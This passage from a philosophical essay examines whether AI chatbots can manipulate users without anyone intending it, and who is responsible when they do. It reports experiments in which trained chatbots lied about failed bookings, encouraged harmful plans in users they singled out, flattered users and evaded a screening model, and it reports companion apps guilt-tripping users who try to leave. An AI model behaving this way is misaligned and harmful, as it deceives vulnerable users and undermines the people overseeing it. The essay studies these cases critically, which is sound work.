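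Even so, Wood and Baron may still disagree in part. Garnett argues in *Coercion* that the idea of coercion combines two overlapping concepts, one for a type of moral wrong and one for a type of moral bad. If "manipulation" is similar, Baron is describing a wrong that someone commits, while Wood is describing a bad thing that can happen to a person's decisions. The customer lost in the cancellation maze suffers that bad thing whether or not anyone has committed a wrong. This is a reason to call the maze manipulative before we know whom to blame, though it doesn't justify letting the company use its own procedures as an excuse.

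Of the four variants of the chatbot that answers "goodbye", this view adds most to our understanding of B. The line exists because the company rewards long conversations, and it would probably have appeared whoever the engineers were, so the company's practice is manipulative even if none of its employees are. The same is true in D, especially if the operator leaves the chatbot alone because his bonus depends on how long users stay. In A the designer manipulates the user, as Baron would say, and the company's practice is also manipulative if it keeps such lines for their effect and drops the ones that let people leave. C is not manipulation, since the fault is unrelated to what the company rewards.

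## Evidence that AI systems learn manipulation nobody asked for

Variant B is an invented case in which training teaches a chatbot to make users feel guilty for leaving. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues could say only that nobody could rule out such cases. They expected much of the manipulation that AI systems learned in practice to come from what training rewarded, but researchers had no agreed way to demonstrate it, even with full access to a model.

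To show that a chatbot learned manipulation nobody asked for, we need both manipulative lines in its output and some reason to think such lines would have been rarer if the training had rewarded something else. We need the second because the chatbot may have imitated the lines, or someone may have written them into its instructions.

### Training on simulated users' ratings

In an early experiment of this kind, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what would happen if a company trained a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They had other language models play the users, because testing on real people would have been expensive and, given the topics, ethically doubtful.

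The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, who rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. They then used a training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, to make replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely. They repeated the cycle with the updated chatbot and new conversations until the ratings stopped rising. Nobody told the chatbot to manipulate anyone, although the researchers chose situations in which they expected manipulation to earn higher ratings.

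In one situation, the chatbot tried to book a flight or a restaurant table for the user, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see this, and they tended to give low ratings when the chatbot told them about the failure. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the trip was a good idea.

In another, users were wondering whether to try something risky, such as gambling. The researchers set up the simulation so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and could then rate the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead.

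In the other two situations, users wanted approval. The chatbot learned to agree with their political views, however extreme, and to encourage harmful plans. For example, a pharmacist was thinking of selling medication taken from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory.

The bookings and the risky choices are clearer examples of manipulation than the pharmacist's case. The pharmacist already wanted to hear that her plan was fine, so the chatbot may have flattered her without changing her mind, which is still bad. In the other two cases, the chatbot gets its rating by giving the user a false belief or by getting the user to choose based on a one-sided account, so the reward depends on the influence, as in the selection example with the guilt line.

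Before training, the chatbot behaved well except in some conversations about risky choices. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that the extra training simply wore away the model's earlier safety training, but a further experiment makes this explanation much less likely.

### How a chatbot learned to pick out a few users

In the conversations where people sought approval for harmful plans, Williams and colleagues divided the users into "gameable" ones, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and others, who rewarded sound advice. The chatbot could read notes about each user, which described the gameable ones as, for instance, gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans and to give nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers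 chose the 2% figure, so it isn't an estimate of how many real people would reward harmful encouragement.

Even a small share of gameable users can affect what a chatbot learns. Suppose that sound advice earns 8 points from most users but only 4 from gameable ones, while encouragement earns 2 from most users and 9 from gameable ones. If 2% of users are gameable, a chatbot that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 4 = 7.92 points, and one that encourages everyone averages 2.14. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart and encourages only the gameable users averages 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02. The gain over sound advice for everyone is only a tenth of a point, but training can still produce this behavior. A company that looked only at average ratings would see a slight improvement.

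Williams and colleagues also tested whether the word "gullible" had itself prompted the chatbot to take advantage of people, as gullible characters in stories often come to harm. In this version, the notes on the two groups differed only in the user's favourite colour. The gameable half of the users liked red, and the other half liked blue. The chatbot still learned to encourage the harmful plans of people who liked red, and it did so faster than when the notes called people gullible, possibly because that word had made the model more careful.

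Nothing in human writing suggests that people who like red should gamble more, so imitation can't explain why the chatbot treated the two groups differently. A general loss of safety training can't explain it either, because that would have affected both groups. The difference in ratings can explain it. The test resembles training a second copy of a chatbot on users who aren't moved by the guilt line, except that both kinds of user took part in the same training. The result is good evidence that a system can come to meet the explanatory condition even though nobody asked it to manipulate people.

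In another version, the chatbot had no notes and the two groups opened their conversations identically, so it could only tell them apart by how they replied. It ended up behaving harmfully in 75% of its conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Some users received harmful encouragement because the chatbot mistook them for gameable ones.

### What the people running the training would notice

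An operator might well miss this behaviour. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language. The models often scored about the same as before training, and when only 2% of users had been gameable, the scores didn't change at all. Adding ordinary safety training improved the scores but did little to stop the harmful encouragement.

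The researchers also had another model screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before each round of training. This helped in some situations. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, much like the sellers who replace a banned late fee with a countdown clock. The new tactic was harder for the screening model to recognise, and the chatbot was still rewarded more when users didn't find out about the error.

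Williams and colleagues also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before answering. It nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it proposed to mislead her for her own benefit. Someone who thinks manipulation requires a motive might take this as evidence of one, and Amélie could have given the same justification. But as the researchers acknowledge, the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always reflect what produces its answers. The colour experiment supports the explanatory condition whether or not the reasoning in the scratchpad is accurate.

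The experiment's main weakness is that it had no real users. A language model playing a gullible person produces the ratings such a person might give, but it has no decision that anyone could distort. So the results show what models can learn in training if some users are gullible, but not how many users are. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether their answers were correct. Williams's team also found similar effects in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which was about three times the size of the Llama model. All of these models are small by 2026 standards.

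### Competing for customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, extended this kind of experiment to competition for an audience. They used a Qwen model and a Llama model, both about the same size as the earlier Llama model. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. Twenty simulated people with different personalities chose their preferred message from each pair, and the researchers trained the model on the majority's choice. In one version, they also trained it to predict what the audience would think of the messages.

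Another model then checked the messages for false claims about products, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Two models, two versions of the training and five measures gave 20 comparisons between a trained model and its untrained original. The measured behaviour became more common in 18 of them, even though the researchers had instructed the models to stick to the truth. For example, the share of the Qwen model's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% in the version that also predicted the audience's thoughts. Other increases were from very low levels. El and Zou report a 57% rise in misleading sales pitches, from 0.9% to 1.4%.

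It is less clear that the reward explains these changes. The Qwen model with the 57% rise won only 50.08% of its contests against the untrained model, where 50% would be a tie. If false claims had become more common because they won customers, the model should have won more often. The Llama model became better at attracting readers on social media while producing less disinformation. Perhaps training a model on lively promotional writing makes it less careful about facts, regardless of which pitches the audience prefers. One could test this by training another copy on pitches picked at random.

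El and Zou also asked real people to compare product descriptions, and participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases. This suggests that the training made the model more persuasive. But a more persuasive description isn't necessarily manipulative, since it may sell more because it is clearer. Overall, the study makes it more plausible that competition produces behaviour like that in variant B, but it is weaker evidence for the explanatory condition than the colour experiment.

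### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

In one well-documented case with real users, OpenAI released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. The new version's responses turned out to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and so made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". The more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of reward that Williams and colleagues had simulated the year before. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI's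 early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thought that the ratings had "likely" amplified the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

This fits the pattern of variant B, but OpenAI doesn't report a test that isolates the ratings. Restoring the earlier version ended the problem, so something in the update was responsible, though it may have been the combination of changes. To measure the ratings' contribution, OpenAI could train a model with everything in the update except the ratings and compare how often it and the updated model flatter people.

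Users' approval also mattered after training. OpenAI let a small number of users try the new version before the release, and says it went ahead partly because they seemed to like it. If they liked it partly because it flattered them, then flattery reached everyone else partly because of its effect on these users, whatever had happened in training. This is a plausible guess, but they may also have liked other things about the update.

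Even then, only some of the flattery would count as manipulation. A user who asks for a poem may be mildly annoyed to hear that her taste is superb, but telling someone who is about to quit his job that his half-formed business plan is brilliant may lead him to make an important decision for a bad reason. OpenAI did not say in its explanations how often cases like the second occurred.

Nothing in either explanation suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted a model that told people what they wanted to hear, and the company's published guidelines for model behaviour explicitly discouraged this. But its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, although none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured it. Some expert testers had said that the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April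 the problem was clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. So the case was like variant D for at least a few hours, except that the operator was already trying to fix the problem.

### Companion apps that won't say goodbye

Chatbots much like the invented one are already on the market. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Each app gave 200 replies, and two of the researchers independently judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

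| App | Replies classed as manipulative |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. Including Flourish, a mental wellbeing app, lowers it to about 31%. The classification is fairly broad. About a third of the replies counted as manipulative made users feel that they were leaving too soon, and a decent friend might say "You're leaving already?" Other replies were harder to excuse, such as "I exist solely for you" followed by a plea to stay, or a description of the companion grabbing the user by the arm. In a later experiment, people rated examples of both kinds as more manipulative than a neutral reply.

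De Freitas and colleagues built their own chatbot to test whether such replies keep people talking. In the experiment, 1,161 people talked to it for fifteen minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or carry on for up to ten minutes. After a friendly goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. After "I exist solely for you" and the plea, they stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.93 messages. After the most effective reply, in which the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages.

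Curiosity explained much of the effect of the promise to say one more thing. With the other replies, people often wrote back because they were angry or wanted to be polite. Enjoyment wasn't why people stayed, and the researchers found no sign that guilt was either. They read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving, so part of the "continued use" was people trying to end the conversation. But a company that rewards long conversations will reward a plea that annoys people as readily as one that makes them feel guilty, as long as they answer it.

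The experiment therefore shows that these replies can have the effect that variant B requires, but not that the apps use them because of that effect. De Freitas and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the replies come from optimising the models, from developers' instructions or from side effects of training, and whether the designers know how common the replies are. Some of the apps also let users create their own characters, so a user who invents a jealous character may be the source of its possessive goodbyes, without anyone at the company being involved.

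Flourish didn't sell premium extras and the other apps did, which may explain why they behaved differently. De Freitas and colleagues take the difference as support for the idea that what an app is designed for affects how it behaves. But Flourish is also meant to support people's mental health, and its makers may have told it to let people leave. Flourish shows that a companion app doesn't have to plead with its users, but with only one app without premium extras, we can't tell whether its incentives or its instructions explain the result.

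### Models that were told what to achieve

Some evaluations from 2026 measure manipulation more carefully but don't address how models learn it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper that defines manipulation as deliberate, tested Gemini 3 Pro in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as getting them to oppose a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. Others talked to a model that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive them and wasn't told to use those techniques. The rest read a set of cards.

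The DeepMind researchers had another model look for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt and false urgency, in the conversations about public policy. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when the model had only its hidden goal of winning people over. The second figure is more relevant here because nobody had asked for those techniques. But the model had a hidden goal in every conversation, so we can't tell from this figure how often it would try to make people feel guilty if its job were simply to inform them.

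The researchers also found that more manipulative replies didn't reliably change more minds. Participants whose conversations contained appeals to guilt or fear were, if anything, less likely to move towards the model's position. If such appeals don't work, it is hard to see how training could have favoured them for their effect, and the model may just be imitating the way people argue. However, the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when a participant was already resisting, which would make the appeals look less effective than they are.

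Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, define AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her. The chatbot in variant B would qualify if its objective is to keep users talking and they don't know this. In their experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a model secretly instructed to pursue a harmful objective. Some saw warnings that named the model's tactics and hidden incentives, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than those of people who saw no warnings. This result is useful for protecting users, but the experiment resembles variant A, since the researchers chose the objective.

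### How to settle the open cases

We can say with some confidence that the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues meet the explanatory condition, though their users were simulated. It is still unclear whether the ChatGPT update and the companion apps meet it, and most of the evidence that could settle this is inside the companies.

A companion company could first read the instructions that it and its users have given the characters. If those instructions tell a character to cling, they are the source of its pleas. Otherwise, the company could run the comparison from the example with the guilt line on its own model. It would train one copy with the usual reward and another with a reward that ignores whether people stay, send both the same few thousand farewells, and have people count the pleas without knowing which copy wrote them.

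Suppose the copy rewarded for keeping people pleads in 30% of its replies, and the copy without that reward pleads in 8%. Then the reward accounts for most of the first copy's pleading, and the rest probably comes from imitation. If both copies plead in 30% of their replies, the reward doesn't explain the pleading.

The company would also have to check how it chooses which version to release. If it tries out several, as in an A/B test, and keeps the one with the longest conversations, pleas can spread even when training doesn't favour them. The comparison between the copies would then come out negative, even though the pleas were there because they prolong conversations.

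Outsiders can do much less. They could repeat the farewell test every month and watch for jumps after an update, but a jump might only mean that someone had rewritten the instructions. Even a company that ran the full comparison would learn only why its chatbot produces pleading messages. We would need to see what its employees wrote to one another to find out whether anyone had wanted those messages or known about them.

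## Whether someone can be wronged when no one is to blame

Suppose a company compares two copies of its companion chatbot and finds that the reward for long conversations produced the guilt line. It then reads through its employees' messages and finds that nobody wanted the line, knew about it or was careless. The user who stayed up talking may still feel that someone has wronged her. There is a simple argument that she is mistaken:

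1. To wrong someone is to breach a duty owed to her.
2. Only an agent can owe a duty.
3. No agent exerted the influence that kept the user talking.
4. So the influence may have harmed her, but it did not wrong her.

If Tom promises Anna that he'll water her plants and doesn't, he wrongs her and not her neighbour. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld treated claims and duties as two sides of the same relation, so Anna has a claim against Tom exactly when Tom owes her a duty.

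It also seems right that only agents can owe duties. In an example from *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025), Tommy destroys Marvin's house, and whether Tommy did wrong depends on whether Tommy is a human being, a giraffe or a strong gust of wind. Marvin loses his house in each case, but a gust of wind has no duty to avoid it.

### Wrongdoing without blame

Even if nobody is to blame, it may not follow that nobody did anything wrong. Derek Parfit described a case of what he called blameless wrongdoing in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose that the right act is always the one with the best consequences. Clare can give her child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one, and she chooses her child out of love. By that standard she acts wrongly. But it would be wrong for her to rid herself of this love, since people who love their children do more good on the whole, so Parfit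 concluded that she isn't to blame.

Clare's case doesn't fully answer the objection, though. If her act was wrong only because she could have done more good, she didn't breach a duty to the stranger in particular, so she didn't wrong anyone.

In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon holds that whether an act is permissible usually depends on the reasons for and against it, whereas blame responds to what the act reveals about someone's attitudes towards other people. A woman who breaks a promise to a friend under terrible strain may fail to do what she owed him without revealing any lack of concern for him. She has still wronged him, because she made the promise to him.

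Some manipulators also seem to wrong people without being to blame. Suppose a prisoner falsely tells a guard that his mother is dying, and plays on her sympathy until she smuggles out a letter. The guard loses her job. After years in a cell with no open way of getting what he needs, the prisoner may have an excuse, but the guard can still say that he wronged her, and it would make sense for him to apologise. Jay Wallace would have to deny that the prisoner wronged her, because he thinks a good excuse shows that the person broke no obligation.

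So people with an excuse can wrong those they manipulate, and so can Manne's Joan, who doesn't know why she gives her presents. But this doesn't show that the user in variant B was wronged, because the prisoner did breach a duty, though with an excuse, and we haven't yet found anyone in B who breached one.

### Whether a chatbot can owe anyone anything

If the chatbot itself could do wrong, variant B would resemble the prisoner's case. Semler distinguishes agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents who can also be responsible for what they do. An agent that could act wrongly but couldn't be responsible for it would leave a genuine responsibility gap. Semler doesn't think either kind of agency requires consciousness, so an AI system could in principle have both. But she argues that existing systems, including large language models, have neither, because they lack mental states and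 so can't act intentionally.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, also argues that language models can't be morally responsible. He thinks responsibility requires an agent that can commit to a course of action and regard it as its own. A language model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, and a procedure then picks one, often partly at random. The same question can therefore get different answers, but Keshet denies that this randomness amounts to choice.

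He accepts that we can evaluate what a model produces. A thermometer's reading can be incorrect even though the thermometer hasn't made a mistake in the way a person does. Similarly, we can call the guilt line unfair without supposing that the chatbot owed the user fairness.

The matter isn't settled. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) contrasts sceptical positions like Keshet's with "accommodating" ones, which hold that a sufficiently complex functional organisation could be enough for moral agency. A defender of the accommodating view might point out that people have commitments, even though commitments don't appear in a description of neurons firing either. So a description of how a model generates words can't by itself show that the model has no commitments.

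We can't settle the question by asking whom people blame, either. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a paper about mock jurors, cites an experiment in which participants blamed a human, a group and an AI-driven robot to roughly the same degree. This is some evidence of how people react, but people also get angry at objects that can't deserve blame, such as printers.

Even if the chatbot did owe the user something, that would do her little good. A chatbot rewarded for long conversations might well prolong this one by apologising at length, which would keep her up even later.

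### What the user can complain of

If the chatbot owes her nothing, one could say that the guilt line was bad for her but wronged no one. She could regret having stayed, warn other people and want someone to remove the line, but she would have no complaint against anybody. On this view, we can accept the argument from duties and still call the line manipulative.

That answer would be right if the company had gone out of business and its chatbot were still running on a forgotten server, but it is less convincing while the company exists. The line is there because it works on people like her. The company gains when she stays, and it could remove the line. Unlike Marvin, who has nobody to ask about the wind, she can reasonably ask the company how the line came about.

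A second possibility is that she has a complaint against whoever runs the system. If the company owes her only reasonable care, it met that duty in B. But it may owe her a companion that doesn't manipulate her, and then it has failed her however careful it was. Ordinary promises often work this way. A baker who promises a couple a wedding cake for Saturday owes them a cake, not just an honest attempt at one. If a power cut ruins it, the baker may not be to blame, but the couple still haven't received what they were owed.

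The company doesn't have to reward long conversations, or offer a companion chatbot at all, so the duty seems to survive the objection that nobody can owe something they can't control. A more serious worry is that such a strict duty would make the company answerable for every effect its product has on anyone. It seems reasonable to limit the duty to manipulative effects that the company's own methods select for. The user in B would then have a complaint, but the user in C, who encountered a random fault, would not.

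Someone who finds even this too strict could still accept a weaker claim. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues for what he calls strict moral answerability. You are answerable for a harm if others can reasonably ask you to explain and justify your conduct. Kiener thinks you are answerable if you caused the harm and had an obligation to guard against harms of that type, even if you were not at fault.

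Kiener's main example comes from Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every reasonable precaution runs over a child. Kiener thinks the child's parents may demand an answer from the driver. It could be as short as "I did my best, and what happened was beyond my control." If he shrugged and said the accident had nothing to do with him, we could blame him for that response.

Kiener supports this with John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to act on doesn't disappear. If you had a reason to take your children to the beach today and couldn't, you now have a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to make it up to them. Likewise, the driver's reason to guard against accidents becomes a reason to do the next best thing, which includes answering to the parents. Kiener doesn't consider this argument conclusive. David Shoemaker, for example, denies that the driver is answerable, because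 the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgement.

If Kiener is right, the user in B can ask the company what produced the line, what precautions it took and what it will do now. The company can avoid blame by showing that it took care, but it must still answer her. A careful company has met its obligations, so she can't yet complain that it has wronged her, but she could if it ignored her questions.

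Third, one could say that the user is the victim of an institutional injustice. Klenk's example of women who had no words for sexual harassment shows how an injustice can persist without anyone now committing it. The user's complaint is then about the practice of profiting from people's reluctance to leave. Other users share this complaint, and she can address it to anyone who maintains the practice or could change it.

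But someone who defends this answer still has to say who owes her what. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a suitably organised group can be an agent. If the company is such an agent and the injustice consists in its breach of a duty, this answer becomes the complaint against whoever runs the system. If there is no such breach, we have to give up the claim that being wronged always involves somebody breaching a duty. Giving up that claim may be right for structural injustice, but it is a large concession to make because of one line from a chatbot.

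For variant B, the complaint against the company seems the most accurate, because the company set up the system, profits from it and can change it. The institutional answer becomes more attractive if every companion app pleads with its users and no single company could afford to stop.

### Responsibility gaps

Even if the company owes the user something, there may be nobody to blame. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn would make this increasingly common. We normally hold the operator responsible for what a machine does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer when it doesn't. For example, a man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

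A learning machine changes the rules it follows while it is in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and it is not an ordinary defect, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that in a growing number of cases, nobody has enough control over what a machine does to be responsible for it.

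Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. Suppose such a weapon commits what would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and they couldn't predict what it would learn. The commanding officer didn't choose the target. According to Sparrow, we can't hold the weapon responsible because that would require being able to punish it, and it can't suffer in a way that we would take seriously.

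Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders don't fully control but are too young to be responsible for them. He thinks using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that we can identify someone responsible for the deaths.

Unlike the lift, which failed at its task, the chatbot succeeded at what the company rewarded. Its developers could have foreseen that some replies would keep people talking by playing on their feelings, even if they couldn't predict the exact words. Since Williams and colleagues published their experiments in 2024, developers who reward user engagement without checking what the chatbot learns from this have had less excuse for not knowing.

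Peter Königs (2022) thinks responsibility gaps are little cause for worry. According to Champagne's *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), Königs accepts that gaps may occur, but only when the harm isn't due to carelessness or malice. A machine's autonomy doesn't excuse a negligent manufacturer or programmer. So people still have a reason to take care, which answers the worry that gaps would remove the pressure to prevent harm.

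Champagne objects that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is. He also thinks the makers of a truly autonomous machine have no control over what it does once they release it, so blaming them for carelessness makes no sense. In his view, it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built it.

This seems too strong even for machines that learn a great deal after their release, because their makers chose what they would learn from. It doesn't fit the chatbot, since the guilt line becomes common under one reward and stays rare under another. As for the definition, Champagne shows at most that a responsibility gap is bad if there is one. Königs could say that this harm doesn't call for blame, so there is no gap in that sense.

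Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) take roughly this position in *The risks of autonomous machines*, arguing that there are no responsibility gaps because either the harm is blameless or the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers, regulators or others. Matthias himself mentions a technician who loses a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and the long delay in radio signals. Nobody is responsible and society bears the loss, but it would be odd to say that a culprit is missing.

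Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, also denies that technology creates such a gap. Kiener goes further and argues that we have too many responsible people rather than too few. After an accident with a self-driving vehicle, the engineers, testers, interface designers and people who checked that the vehicle met the rules may all be answerable. The difficulty is then practical, since each can tell the victim to ask someone else.

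By contrast, Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), thinks we should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps, because handing a tragic choice to a machine can spare people the burden of making it. This may be a good reason to let a machine decide which of two patients gets the last hospital bed, but it doesn't apply to letting a user say goodnight, which involves no tragic choice.

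These disagreements are easier to handle if we separate blame from other kinds of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the responsibility gap is a set of problems. Even if nobody at the company in B deserves blame, the company may still owe its users an explanation. If it gives them one, the only thing still missing seems to be someone to blame, and there may be no such person.

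### Preventing it from happening again

Klenk concedes that if people can be manipulated without a manipulator, we face a responsibility gap, and that some questions about who is responsible for what has already happened may have no satisfactory answer. He replies that we can still ask whether the people who invented or deployed the technology are responsible, much as we can ask this about a soldier's superiors whether or not the soldier is responsible. He also argues that the ethics of technology should focus on forward-looking responsibility, the duty to prevent manipulated behaviour in future.

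We can prevent manipulative influence without finding a culprit, but that doesn't settle whether the user has already been wronged. A lifeguard has a duty to rescue a drowning swimmer whether someone wronged him by pushing him in or he got a cramp.

The duty also has to belong to someone specific, or everybody may leave it to somebody else. In B it falls most naturally on the company, which has the records of the conversations and can change what it rewards, while a user sees only her own conversation. If the company neglects the duty, people can blame it for that, so appealing to forward-looking responsibility postpones the question of blame but doesn't remove it.

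### The worry that companies will use this as an excuse

A company accused of manipulating its users might welcome the claim that manipulation doesn't require anyone to be at fault. Handing decisions to a machine already makes it easier to avoid criticism. A post on the Blog of the APA (2023) gives the example of a woman who applies for a loan. If a human adviser turns her down, she can ask why and complain to his supervisor, but if a computer does, she may be unable to find out how it reached its decision. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous AI agents could be spread so widely that it loses its force.

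Manipulation doesn't require a culprit, but a particular case may still have one. A pathologist can establish that a man died of poisoning before anyone knows whether it was murder, and that finding doesn't excuse a murderer. A rule that manipulation requires a culprit would be more useful to a company looking for an excuse, since the company could then answer the charge by showing that all its employees had meant well.

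The worry still has some basis, because investigations often end once people conclude that nobody is to blame, and the company usually holds the evidence. A company that claims to have taken care should have to show what it checked and when. Otherwise it would benefit from keeping poor records. Even Matthias said, in an interview for The Irish Times' *Things happen every day for which no one is held responsible* (2023), that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

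Insisting on a culprit can also lead to unfair blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* mentions Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the human operator closest to an automated system bears too much of the responsibility. At the companion company, that operator might be a junior employee who overlooked one complaint among hundreds.

Separating the two judgements also has a practical benefit, because people can act before anyone has settled who was at fault. A food company recalls contaminated ice cream without waiting to learn how the bacteria got in. The chatbot's operator can likewise replace the guilt line, tell users about it and change the reward straight away. These steps don't imply that anyone did something blameworthy, but reprimanding an engineer does, so that should wait until fault is settled.

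To act early, the operator still needs evidence of why some replies make users stay longer, even if he doesn't need to know who is to blame for them. If he removes every such reply, he might remove one that gave a distressed user a good reason to stay and talk about where to get help.

### When the operator finds out

Variants B and D differ only in what the operator knows, and that difference is enough to make him blameworthy. Suppose he receives a user's complaint on a Monday in March. A single complaint might be a misunderstanding, so he doesn't yet know there is a pattern. On Tuesday he searches the records and finds that the chatbot answered 300 of the last 1,000 goodbyes with a guilt trip, and that those users stayed longer. He could have replaced these answers with a plain farewell by Wednesday, but the chatbot is still giving them in June.

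He wasn't to blame before the complaint arrived, and by June he clearly is. There may be no exact moment when this changed. He needed time to check the complaint and fix the problem, and how much time is reasonable depends on how difficult the repair is and how badly the line affects people. But he can't put off blame by refusing to look. If he had left the records unread on Tuesday because he suspected what was in them, his ignorance would have been his own fault.

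Knowing about the line doesn't always make someone blameworthy for leaving it in place. An employee who can't change the chatbot may have done enough if he reports the line to someone who can. The operator may also have a good reason to delay. If the only quick remedy is to switch the chatbot off, and some users depend on it, he might be right to give them a week's notice, but that wouldn't justify a delay of three months.

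In a larger company, the support worker who reads complaints about the line may never have spoken to the engineer who sets the reward and could remove the line. Both may be blameless, but whoever arranged the company so that complaints never reach the engineers may be at fault.

A warning can also shift responsibility from one business to another. Sparrow thinks that if a weapon's makers have disclosed that it may attack the wrong targets, those who send it into battle anyway take on the responsibility. Similarly, if a supplier told the operator that its model tends to cling to users, the operator could hardly claim not to have expected it. Matthias adds that a manufacturer who doesn't properly disclose a machine's dangers may be responsible for selling it. But a company can't pass responsibility on to its users by mentioning emotional pressure deep in its terms of service, because few users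 will read that far and they have no way of repairing the chatbot.

What the operator learns in March doesn't make him blameworthy for what happened in February. If one user stayed because of the guilt line in February and another stayed because of it in June, only the June user can blame the operator for the manipulation. The company wronged both users if it owes them a chatbot that doesn't manipulate them, but only the June user if it owes them just reasonable care. On Kiener's view, the February user can still ask for an explanation, and if the operator now hides what he knows from her, she can blame him for that.

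## Legal rules against influence that need no guilty party

Since the eighteenth century, English courts have set aside gifts made under religious influence. Most recipients in the early cases were dishonest, but in 1887 the Court of Appeal heard a case in which the recipient's motives seemed perfectly good.

Courts decide such cases under the doctrine of undue influence, which has two forms. Actual undue influence involves something like a threat or a fraud. In presumed undue influence, the giver only has to show that she trusted the recipient or was under their sway, and that friendship, charity or other ordinary motives can't explain so large a gift. The recipient must then show that she gave it freely. If the recipient can't, the court sets the gift aside and the property goes back. In *Daniel v Drew* (2005), Lord Justice Ward said that actual undue influence requires someone to have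 acted to twist the giver's mind. In presumed undue influence, the problem is more often that nobody made sure she could get independent advice.

### The gifts to the sisterhood

In 1868 a London vicar introduced Miss Allcard, who was 26, to the Sisters of the Poor, an Anglican sisterhood that did charitable work. Her wealthy father died the same year and left her an inheritance. She joined the sisterhood, took a vow of poverty and accepted a rule of obedience to its head, Miss Skinner. From 1871 she gave Miss Skinner large sums of money and railway stock. She left in 1879 to become a Roman Catholic, and in 1885 she sued to recover £10,171. *Allcard v Skinner* (Allen, 2022) puts that at roughly £1.3 million in 2020 money.

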